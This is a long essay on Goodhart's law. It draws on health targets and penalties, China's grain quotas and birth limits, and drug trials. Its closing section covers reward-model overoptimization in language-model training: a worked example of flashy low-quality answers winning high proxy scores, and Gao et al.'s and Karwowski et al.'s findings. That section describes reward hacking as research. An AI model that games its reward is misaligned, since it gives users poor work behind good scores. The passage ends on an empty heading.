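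A target can save lives on average and still do serious harm in a badly run hospital, so Stafford does not contradict the national estimate. Gruber and colleagues' data also begin two years after the scandal broke, when the lower threshold already allowed hospitals to keep one patient in 20 longer than four hours.

### American penalties for readmissions

In the United States, many older patients return to hospital within a month of leaving, some because the hospital discharged them too early or arranged poor follow-up care. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program for Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. From October 2012, Medicare cut payments to hospitals with above-average readmissions after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. It adjusted the comparison for how ill each hospital's patients were. The maximum cut rose from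 1% to 3%, and Medicare later added other conditions.

According to *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the agency that advises Congress on Medicare, 81% of hospitals faced a penalty for excess readmissions in 2018, and the average penalty was $217,000. One excess readmission for heart failure cost a hospital almost five times the price of the original stay. Penalties for deaths were much smaller, so a hospital had a financial reason to refuse a patient it should have readmitted.

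Readmissions fell after 2010, but patients did not stop coming back. They could return to the emergency department, or spend a night or more in a hospital bed "under observation", and neither counted as a readmission. MedPAC tracked all three from 2010 to 2016:

| Patients returning within 30 days | Change for penalised conditions | Change for other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | −2.8 points | −2.2 points |
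| Readmitted or under observation | −1.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Any of these, or an emergency visit | +0.3 points | +0.7 points |

MedPAC considers the rise in observation stays small, but it offset more than a third of the fall in readmissions for the penalised conditions. The penalties probably did not cause most of the shift toward observation and emergency care, because the rise also offset nearly a third of the fall for other conditions, and emergency visits grew among older people who had not recently been in hospital.

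### Whether the penalties led to more deaths

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays over four periods of 30 months. Two came before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. They measured how much the death rate in the 30 days after discharge changed from each period to the next:

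| Change in death rate | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two periods before the law | +0.27 points | +0.04 points |
| After the law passed | +0.49 points | +0.26 points |
| After penalties began | +0.52 points | +0.44 points |

Deaths after heart attacks did not rise in this way. For heart failure and pneumonia, most of the increase in deaths was among patients who had not returned to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed to be admitted.

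Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, reached the opposite conclusion using records from the same Medicare population. They tracked monthly death rates and checked whether the trend changed when the law passed or the penalties began. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007, and the trend did not change significantly at either date.

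For heart failure, the difference may come largely from how the two teams handled that earlier rise. Suppose the death rate is flat until October 2007, then rises by 0.017 points a month with no change in 2010 or 2012. The average for each period would then exceed the previous period's average by 0.26, 0.51 and 0.51 points. These increases almost exactly match what Wadhera and colleagues found, so they would have seen an acceleration even though the trend never changed after 2007. The example does not fit pneumonia, where the increases kept getting larger.

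Khera and colleagues also cannot rule out some harm. At the upper end of their 95% confidence interval, the heart failure trend steepened enough after the law to add 0.45 points to the death rate within 30 months.

Counting only deaths after discharge can also mislead, because they can rise while the overall death rate stays the same. Between 2006 and 2014, the share of pneumonia patients who died in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0%, while the share who died in the month after leaving rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined death rate stayed at about 13.2%. Some very sick patients who would once have died in hospital were probably dying soon after they left. When Wadhera and colleagues instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions.

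Doctors were also treating milder heart failure without a hospital stay, so initial admissions per person fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016, and the patients admitted were sicker on average. After adjusting for this, MedPAC found that deaths fell for all three conditions. But the adjustment depends on diagnoses recorded by the hospitals, which have reasons to make their patients look as ill as possible.

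Critics of the programme sometimes assume that death rates would have fallen a lot without it. In a table published by the American College of Cardiology, the death rate after heart failure falls from 7.9% in 2008 to 6.6% in 2014 without the programme, while the actual rate rises to 9.2%. But the actual rate had already reached 8.1% in 2009, before Congress passed the law.

A better comparison is between hospitals that had more reason to fear the penalties and those that had less. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, attributes two thirds of the fall in readmissions to the programme. About half of that reduction came from better care, and the rest from hospitals becoming more selective about whom they readmitted. Deaths from heart attacks fell, but in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, Gupta reports no meaningful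 effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia.

Another possibility is that the penalties had very little effect. Hospitals pay a penalty only if their readmissions are above average, and the penalty grows with each excess readmission. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (2021) tests whether the pattern in hospitals' later results changes at the point where the penalty starts to grow, and finds little effect. This method could miss a response shared by hospitals on both sides of that point, for example if those just below it also responded because they feared a penalty the next year.

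Most of the evidence is now against a large increase in deaths, although a small one among heart failure patients remains possible. According to later figures reported by AJMC, a managed care journal, deaths soon after discharge for heart failure peaked in 2013 and then fell while the penalties continued. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, is expanding the programme. Under its rule *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), readmissions after sepsis will count towards penalties from the 2030 fiscal year.

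### Paying British family doctors for good care

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which Britain introduced in April 2004, pays family doctors for meeting indicators such as the share of diabetic patients with well-controlled blood pressure. It began with 146 indicators and could provide about a quarter of a practice's income. Because the scheme rewarded some parts of care and ignored others, researchers could compare the two.

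Doran and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, used records from 148 English practices to study 23 rewarded activities and 19 unrewarded ones. They projected each activity's 2000–2003 trend forward and compared actual care with the projection.

In the first year of the scheme, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before. Their improvement then levelled off, and by the third year 14 were still above their projections. Unrewarded care kept to its earlier trend in the first year but had fallen significantly below it by the third. It was still better than before the scheme, but had improved a little more slowly than the trend predicted. A projection from three years of data is uncertain, and progress might have slowed anyway, but an evaluation that stopped after one year would have missed this shortfall.

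Stephen Campbell and colleagues reported in 2009 that continuity of care, which the scheme did not measure, fell as soon as the payments began and did not recover. Patients had become less likely to see their usual doctor. A separate government target for quick appointments could also have caused the change.

### What happened when payments stopped

In 2014 the health service in England stopped paying for some of these indicators. Minchin and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 12 of them in 2,819 practices and found that recorded performance fell immediately on all 12. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records mentioned advice on diet, exercise or smoking fell by 62 percentage points. The share of patients with an underactive thyroid who had a recorded thyroid test fell by 12 points.

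Doctors have to enter advice in the patient's record by hand, while laboratories send test results to it automatically. Much of the fall in recorded advice may therefore mean that doctors still gave advice but stopped recording it, and some of the earlier improvement may also have been a change in recording rather than in care. The fall in thyroid tests must mostly have been a real loss of care.

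Scotland abolished the whole framework in 2016 while England kept most of it, so Morales and colleagues (2023) could compare the two. Three years later, Scotland performed significantly worse than expected from England's results on 10 of 16 indicators. For example, the share of stroke patients with well-controlled blood pressure was about 17 percentage points lower than expected.

Kontopantelis and colleagues (2014) found that performance mostly held steady after earlier withdrawals of payments in Britain, but doctors still had some reason to keep up the care because related indicators still carried payments. At Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, eye screening for diabetic patients rose from 84.9% to 88.1% over five years with payments, then fell to 80.5% over four years without them. The final rate was lower than in the first year of payments, which could happen if money had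 replaced some of the staff's willingness to do the work unpaid.

If the payments in England had been diverting a lot of effort from other care, that care should have improved when some of the payments stopped. Minchin and colleagues also followed six indicators that still carried payments, and these hardly changed. But practices were already doing well on them, so this is a weak test of whether neglected care recovers.

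### Why uncounted outcomes fared differently

The four-hour target could help emergency patients even when their doctors cared only about avoiding a fine, because stroke and sepsis patients do better with faster treatment. Reducing readmissions doesn't help patients as reliably. Some readmissions result from bad care, but others save the patient's life, and patients who die at home are never readmitted. KFF Health News' *Higher Hospital Readmissions Aren’t Linked To Fewer Deaths, Study Finds* describes hospitals with unusually high readmissions but low death rates for all three of the original conditions. Ashish Jha, then at Harvard, told its reporters that most measures of hospital quality move together, and doubted that readmissions were a trustworthy measure.

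Even when an indicator is based on good medical evidence, paying doctors to meet it may not reduce deaths. Britain paid family doctors for treatments known to prevent heart attacks and strokes, but Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared Britain with other rich countries and found no significant effect of the scheme on deaths. Doctors were already improving this care before the payments began, so the payments may have added too little to affect mortality.

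Effort seems to shift most easily toward counted care when counted and uncounted care compete for the same staff or appointments. At the eye hospital, cancelling a follow-up freed a slot for a new patient. Similarly, payments for clinic births in India probably drew health workers away from vaccination. In the emergency department, by contrast, the patient close to the time limit was often the one who needed fast treatment to survive. Treating that patient sooner helped meet the target and improved the patient's chance of survival, as long as it did not take a doctor away from someone sicker.

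Whether a target pulls doctors away from the sickest patients may depend on how many doctors are available. Gruber and colleagues say that departments often had a senior doctor with time to step in when the unit for serious cases got busy. Stafford, by contrast, was cutting posts. The new contract for family doctors brought extra money, which many practices used to hire nurses, and this may be why unrewarded care improved more slowly rather than getting worse. No study varied staffing separately from the target, so it is uncertain how much staffing mattered. But the estimate that the four-hour target saved lives comes from years when hospitals were close to meeting it. England as a whole has not met the 95% standard since 2015, and in crowded departments the same deadline could more easily draw doctors away from the sickest patients.

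## Policies and treatments that pushed one measure to an extreme

England's four-hour rule allowed hospitals to miss the limit for a few patients, and British family doctors could ignore the payments tied to their targets and still earn a living. If harm to other goals grows with pressure, we may see little of it under targets like these. China has twice pushed much harder on a single measure, first grain and later births. Medical trials offer a cleaner test because researchers can randomly choose which patients have a measurement pushed unusually far.

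### Grain targets in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Grain would feed the new factory workers and pay for imported machinery. The state already controlled farming, had banned private trade in grain, and had stopped peasants from leaving their villages.

The government gave most counties a target for grain yield that depended on their region. Bowdoin College's *Crop Procurement* quotes the figures in catties per mu. (A catty is half a kilogram, and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare.)

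| Region | Normal yield | Target |
|---|---|---|
| North of the Yellow River | 153 | 400 |
| Between the Yellow and Huai rivers | 145 | 500 |
| South of the Huai River | 269 | 800 |

In 1958, Chinese officials reported harvests that no farmer could have grown. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 catties per mu. By September a claim for rice in Guangdong had reached 60,437, or about 45 kilograms per square metre. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that overstated their 1958 harvests, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated but discounted them far too little. The vice premier for agriculture told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tons, and at worst 375 million, when it was actually about 200 million.

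These reports determined how much grain the state took. According to He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, the government told officials to collect 80–90% of the surplus. Suppose a commune harvests 200 tons and needs 150 for food and seed. At a rate of 85%, the state takes

0.85 × (200 − 150) = 42.5 tons,

and the commune keeps enough. If its officials report 300 tons, the state takes 0.85 × (300 − 150) = 127.5 tons. That leaves 72.5, less than half of what the commune needs.

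Between 1957 and 1959, the amount of grain the Chinese state took from farmers rose by 40% while grain output fell by 13%. Officials who could not find enough grain accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations. The government also believed that China had a surplus. In 1959 it therefore cut the area sown with grain by about 10% and exported 4.16 million tons, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

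Villages ran out of food in early 1960, and hungry people then grew less food. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, attributed about half of the collapse in output to the state taking so much grain that farm workers became weak, and over a quarter to moving labour and land out of farming. In a 2005 revision, Li and Yang lowered these two causes' combined share from about 80% to 61%.

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Nobody kept a reliable count at the time, so researchers have relied on later censuses and Communist Party archives.

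### Why more people died where more grain grew

The countryside as a whole seems to have had enough food. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the 1959 harvest left rural people with an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state took its share, and that 804 were needed to prevent mass deaths. Even if the official figures are fairly inaccurate, food must have been very unevenly distributed.

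More people died in the provinces that grew more grain per head. In normal years, deaths and grain production had no clear relationship. Exaggerated harvest figures could have produced this pattern, so Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population instead, and the pattern remained. It also appeared across counties when they used the number of survivors from each birth year instead of official death figures.

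Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests. They illustrate this with two regions that each need 100 tons of grain:

| Tons of grain | More productive region | Less productive region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 |
| Left after the fall | 94 | 107 |

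The more productive region loses 50 tons to the bad harvest and the other loses 34. Because neither quota changes, only the more productive region goes hungry. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine's deaths.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was inherently so rigid. When floods ruined harvests in 1954, the government cut Hubei's grain quota from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million. Collection rose and fell with harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They take this pattern as evidence that leaders in Beijing did not know how bad things were. Provincial officials evidently did, because by 1959 they were selling more grain back to villages in the worst-hit areas. The central government did not start systematic relief until 1961. Deaths then fell from about 10 million to about 2 million in a year, even though rural people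 had less grain on average than in 1960.

This is good evidence that relief could have come sooner, but weaker evidence that leaders were ignorant, since leaders who preferred not to know would have acted in much the same way. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the false harvest reports at a Party meeting in 1959, and Mao purged him, which gave other officials even more reason to keep quiet.

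Counties with higher yield targets had higher death rates during China's Great Famine. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) compared counties on either side of the boundaries between target regions. An increase of one standard deviation in the yield target raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per 1,000 people. In the years just before the famine, the death rate from all causes had been about 11 per 1,000.

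Officials' fear and ambition also affected how much grain they took. In 1957 and 1958 the Party had purged hundreds of thousands of alleged "rightists", many of them local officials. In a study of about 1,400 counties, He and Wu found that where more people had been purged, the remaining officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found more excessive grain collection in provinces whose leaders were only alternate members of the Party's Central Committee and so had more to gain from pleasing Mao. Meng and colleagues found that political zeal explained little after accounting for each province's productivity. But they had full data on zeal for only 17 provinces, so the county study is better evidence on this point.

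China's later growth targets also encouraged officials to invent figures. Inflated harvest figures had led the state to take food from the people who grew it, but inflating GDP did not by itself deprive anyone of anything.

### China's limits on births

In the 1970s China's government pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between children and have fewer of them. In 1980 it told most couples to stop at one, hoping to keep the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. It divided this goal into birth quotas for provinces, which passed them down to counties and villages. Couples needed a permit to have a child and faced heavy fines if they had one without it. Local officials who exceeded their quotas risked their careers. In 1983 alone doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. From 1984 many rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl.

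Many parents wanted at least one son, partly because sons traditionally supported them in old age. If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of having no son is one in eight for a couple with three children and one in two for a couple with one. The limit therefore made it much more likely that parents would have no son, just as ultrasound was making it possible to learn a baby's sex before birth. Some parents aborted female fetuses, and others abandoned or neglected baby girls.

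*The "Missing Girls" of China and the Unintended Consequences of the One Child Policy* (Ebenstein, 2010) compares fines for unauthorised births across regions and over time. Higher fines were associated with fewer births but more boys per girl. The national rise in the sex ratio came from sex selection in first and second births. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because regions might have raised fines for reasons that also affected the sex ratio. South Korea's sex ratio also rose steeply in the 1980s, so son preference, small families and ultrasound can produce the same result without a legal limit on births. But the evidence from fines suggests that China's limits made the imbalance worse.

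Ebenstein and Sharygin (2009), in *The Consequences of the "Missing Girls" of China*, count 22 million more men than women among people born between 1980 and 2000. A surplus of about 10 million would have been normal for that many births, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls even without sex selection. Some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered. Shi and Kennedy (2016) point out that China counted about four million more 20-year-olds in 2010 than births in 1990, and that these extra people included about a million more women than men. Parents had hidden daughters to avoid fines, and village officials often had their own reasons not to report them.

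Researchers disagree about how much the policy lowered fertility. Chinese women had about 5.8 children each in 1970 and about 2.8 in 1979, so most of the fall came before the one-child rule. Thailand's fertility fell from a similar level to about two by 1990 without compulsion. Whyte, Wang and Cai therefore argued in 2015 that the official claim of 400 million births prevented was a myth, and that economic development would have lowered fertility anyway. But the campaign of the 1970s was also coercive, so the early fall does not show what would have happened without government pressure. Daniel Goodkind, a demographer, compared China with other countries and estimated in 2017 that all its birth restrictions since 1971 had reduced the population in 2015 by 360–520 million, counting the descendants that the people never born would have had. Such estimates depend heavily on which countries are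 used to represent China without birth limits. Fertility has fallen further since the government began allowing all couples a second child in 2016, which suggests that by then the limit was preventing few births.

Smaller families brought benefits. Women spent less of their lives pregnant or caring for infants, and for several decades China had fewer children for each working adult to support. Many urban daughters without brothers received schooling that their parents might otherwise have given a son. The evidence on whether smaller families improved schooling in general is mixed. Using data on twins, Rosenzweig and Zhang found that an extra child reduced investment in each child's schooling, but they judged the policy's total contribution modest. Nancy Qian found that in rural areas a second child made the first more likely to attend school. If fertility would have fallen anyway, many of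 these benefits would have come without compulsion.

### Pushing blood sugar towards normal

Doctors track diabetes with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months and is usually below 6% in healthy people. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, the patients with the lowest HbA1c had the fewest complications. *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control* says this finding reinforced a strategy of "the lower, the better".

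The ACCORD trial tested that strategy in North America on 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Researchers randomly assigned them to an HbA1c target below 6% or to one of 7.0–7.9%. According to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*, the patients' average age was 62, their average HbA1c was 8.3%, and 35% had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event.

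| | Target below 6% | Target 7.0–7.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,128 | 5,123 |
| Typical HbA1c reached | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Non-fatal heart attacks | 186 | 235 |
| Deaths from heart and circulatory disease | 135 | 94 |
| All deaths | 257 | 203 |

Blood sugar and non-fatal heart attacks fell, but more patients died. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment because of the deaths after about three and a half years, two years earlier than planned. The estimated increase in the risk of death was 22% (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%), so the true increase may have been small. The trial's designers had expected the lower target to protect patients, but the interval includes only increases in risk.

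NEJM Journal Watch reports a later analysis that could attribute few of the deaths to dangerously low blood sugar, even though episodes that needed medical help were about three times as common in the intensive group. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* (2026) still describes researchers as linking the harm to these episodes. In the later analysis, the extra deaths occurred only among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%, so the patients who died were mostly not those with the lowest blood sugar. They may have been those who responded poorly while their doctors kept adding drugs. If so, the attempt to lower blood sugar did more harm than low blood sugar itself. This comparison was not randomized, though, and patients who respond poorly may be sicker to begin with.

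A 2023 reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusts for patients who switched treatments and concludes that the intensive treatment reduced deaths. That result depends on assumptions about why patients switched, whereas the comparison of 257 deaths with 203 relies only on random assignment.

Less strict blood sugar targets have had better results. The *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* (2017) summarise trials in which getting HbA1c below 7% reduced damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. In recently diagnosed patients, tight control also reduced heart disease after about ten years. ACCORD and two other trials set lower targets and found no overall reduction in heart disease, though only ACCORD found a significant rise in deaths. These results fit a pattern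 in which lowering HbA1c helps only up to a point. But the trials with lower targets also enrolled people who had had diabetes for longer, so the difference in targets may not fully explain the results.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. Many were already prescribing drugs that could suppress the beats, hoping to save lives.

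The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. It enrolled heart attack survivors who averaged at least six extra beats an hour. Before the main comparison, each patient tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue. Researchers then randomly assigned 755 patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide and 743 to take matching placebos.

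Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 patients taking the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 taking placebos (3.5%). The researchers had stopped both drugs in 1989, when the difference became clear. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped in 1991 because it caused more deaths in the first two weeks and showed no sign of a later benefit.

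The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, since the trial admitted only patients in whom they worked. But the extra beats were probably in large part a sign of damaged heart muscle, which also caused the sudden deaths, and suppressing them did not repair the muscle. That alone would have made the drugs useless rather than harmful, but they also slowed electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm, especially where the muscle is short of blood.

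Without a placebo group, an observant doctor could easily have missed this, because 63 deaths among 755 heart attack survivors would not have looked surprising and the patients' heart recordings would have looked much better than before.

### Blood pressure and cholesterol

Pushing hard on one measure sometimes keeps improving the outcomes correlated with it. Across large populations, people with lower blood pressure have fewer heart attacks and strokes, down to a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of about 115. The SPRINT trial assigned 9,361 Americans at high risk of heart disease, but without diabetes, to a systolic target of below 120 or below 140. The comparison ended early, in 2015, because the lower target was working so well. In the lower-target group, 155 people died, compared with 210 in the higher-target group. Kidney injury and fainting were more common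 with the lower target, but the fall in deaths easily outweighed them.

Aiming for lower blood pressure helped less in ACCORD than in SPRINT. *Severe hypoglycemia symptoms, antecedent behaviors, immediate consequences* notes that some ACCORD patients were also randomly assigned to one of the two blood pressure targets used in SPRINT. The lower target reduced strokes but not deaths. In 2024 a larger Chinese trial of people with diabetes, BPROAD, found that a target below 120 reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by about a fifth. ACCORD may have had too few patients to detect a benefit of that size.

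Lowering LDL cholesterol, which builds up in artery walls, is another success. In the FOURIER trial, 27,564 people with heart or artery disease, nearly all already on statins, received either the newer drug evolocumab or a placebo. Evolocumab lowered typical LDL from 92 to 30 milligrams per decilitre, far below the level of most healthy adults. Over about two years, 9.8% of patients on the drug had a major heart or artery problem, compared with 11.3% of those on the placebo. Total deaths did not fall, but the trial was short.

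The drug used to lower LDL also matters. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 72%. Judged only by these results, it would have looked better than many drugs that save lives. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 of those not taking it, and its maker abandoned it in 2006. It also raised blood pressure and affected hormones that regulate salt.

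### What made some extreme pushes harmful

A target can start out very close to the goal and still do enormous damage if people can raise the reported figure without raising what it measures. In CAST, the target was further from the goal, since the extra heartbeats were largely a symptom. But few indicators are closer to survival than the amount of food people have, and the Great Leap Forward went wrong because officials were rewarded for reported grain and the state then took real grain based on those reports.

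Distance from the usual range is also a poor guide to whether pushing a measure will do harm. FOURIER pushed LDL to levels seldom seen in adults and found benefits, while ACCORD found harm when aiming for a blood sugar level that most healthy people have. ACCORD did leave the observed range in another way, by using several drugs to try to bring HbA1c below 6%. The good health of people who are naturally below 6% was poor evidence about patients who needed those drugs. The highest of the 1958 harvest claims, however, were the least trustworthy, like the extreme scores in models with heavy-tailed errors.

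Side effects of the method explain more of the difference. The CAST drugs disturbed the heart's rhythm, torcetrapib raised blood pressure, and fines for births gave parents who wanted a son a stronger reason to use sex selection. Side effects can also be good. Empagliflozin, a newer diabetes drug, lowered blood sugar only modestly in a 2015 trial but reduced deaths by about a third, so most of its benefit probably came from its effects on the heart and kidneys.

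How long the harm lasted depended mostly on feedback. CAST's monitors compared deaths in the drug and placebo groups during the trial, so they could stop the drugs within two years of its start. China's leaders had closed the grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and punished people who reported bad news. They kept exporting grain while millions starved.

In the Chinese cases, higher yield targets were associated with more deaths, and higher fines with more boys per girl. But neither these cases nor the trials identify a level of pressure below which the harm disappears. Most of the trials compared only two levels of treatment intensity, so they cannot show the point at which intensifying treatment becomes harmful, and in SPRINT the more intensive treatment had better results.

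These cases also overstate how often extreme pushes end badly, because writers on Goodhart's law remember the disasters. The smallpox campaign pushed the number of cases to zero, and countries could then stop vaccinating against the disease. Nobody has a list of all the policies that pushed one measure very hard, so nobody can calculate what share did harm. Medicine comes closer to having such a list, because researchers publish so many trials. Ciani and colleagues (2013) compared 84 trials that judged treatments mainly by a proxy, such as a laboratory result, with 101 that used outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death. The estimated benefits were on average about 47% larger in the trials that used proxies. In this less selected sample, the typical problem was that proxies exaggerated the benefit, which is much milder than what happened in CAST.

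## What happens to other goals when an AI system is trained hard on one

Researchers who train AI systems can look directly for the point at which pushing harder on a proxy starts to do harm, which most of the medical trials could not locate. They can start from the same system many times, push a little harder each time, and measure the goal the proxy stands for. The weakness of these experiments is that the "true" goal is usually another stand-in, such as a larger model or the score in a simulation.

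### Training on a reward model

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use thousands of these choices to train a reward model to score answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this set-up.

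The reward model learned mostly from the kinds of answers the original model tended to give, but training can make other kinds common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three possible answers, one of them rare. In a version with simple numbers, the original model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49%, and a poor but flashy one 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The reward model weights quality at 60% and flashiness, which only the rare answer has, at 40%, so it scores them 0.54, 0.30 and 0.58.

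Across the original model's answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.90, the same as GDP per capita and the index of basics. If the penalty for moving away has strength λ, training ideally ends with each answer having a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score / λ).

A smaller λ means more optimisation pressure:

| Penalty λ | Good answers | Mediocre answers | Flashy answers | Average score | Average true quality |
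|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 91% | 1% | 8% | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Quality improves at first because the model stops giving mediocre answers. As the penalty weakens, the flashy answer's slightly higher score outweighs its rarity, and quality falls well below where it began, even though the score rises at every step.

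### The curve in real language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's score for its output.

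One way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score then followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. Its square, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. The score peaks when d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.3, it would peak at 0.83 with the best of about 43 answers, then fall to 0.66 with the best of 1,000 and 0.16 with the best of 60,000.

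Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, gave a similar rise and fall, but its formula has β × log d in place of β × d.

Models reached a higher gold score when the proxy was larger or had been trained on more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In a test of only two sizes, the larger language model gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Penalising movement away from the original model worked much like stopping training early. It kept the model from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

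Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better among those the proxy was trained on, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The gold judge is the main limitation. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and an experiment without people cannot measure that error. The gold judge and the proxies were also similar models that may have missed the same flaws. If so, people might have noticed the answers getting worse before the gold judge's scores fell.

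Later work found the same pattern when developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

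Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest possible improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of K and log M),

where K is the KL divergence that training allows and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes log M, extra pressure cannot help and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful amount of pressure, but it raises the best possible improvement by only about 41%.

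They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for about 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. With the smallest proxies, log M itself fit about equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but on both curves each comparison adds less than the last. The judge was again a model, so the result has the same weakness as Gao and colleagues'.

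### How often the true goal falls, and what stopping early costs

Optimising a proxy harder does not always harm the true goal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built many small artificial worlds, such as grids in which a program must find an exit. They gave each world a randomly chosen true reward and a series of proxies, some close to the true reward and others largely unrelated to it, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

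That figure includes every fall, however small. It also depends on the mixture of worlds and proxies used, so it is not an estimate of how often real AI systems will have the problem.

Their explanation is geometric. In these worlds, the possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Optimisation first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true reward. Neth's example of happiness and beauty works similarly, since happiness could rise without reducing beauty until the spare budget ran out.

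If developers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can calculate when further training might lower the true reward, and stop there. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the world. The rule stops training as soon as continuing could harm any goal within that angle of the proxy, even if it would help most of them. If developers underestimate the angle, they may do no better than if they had not stopped early.

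### Proxies that work only for ordinary behaviour

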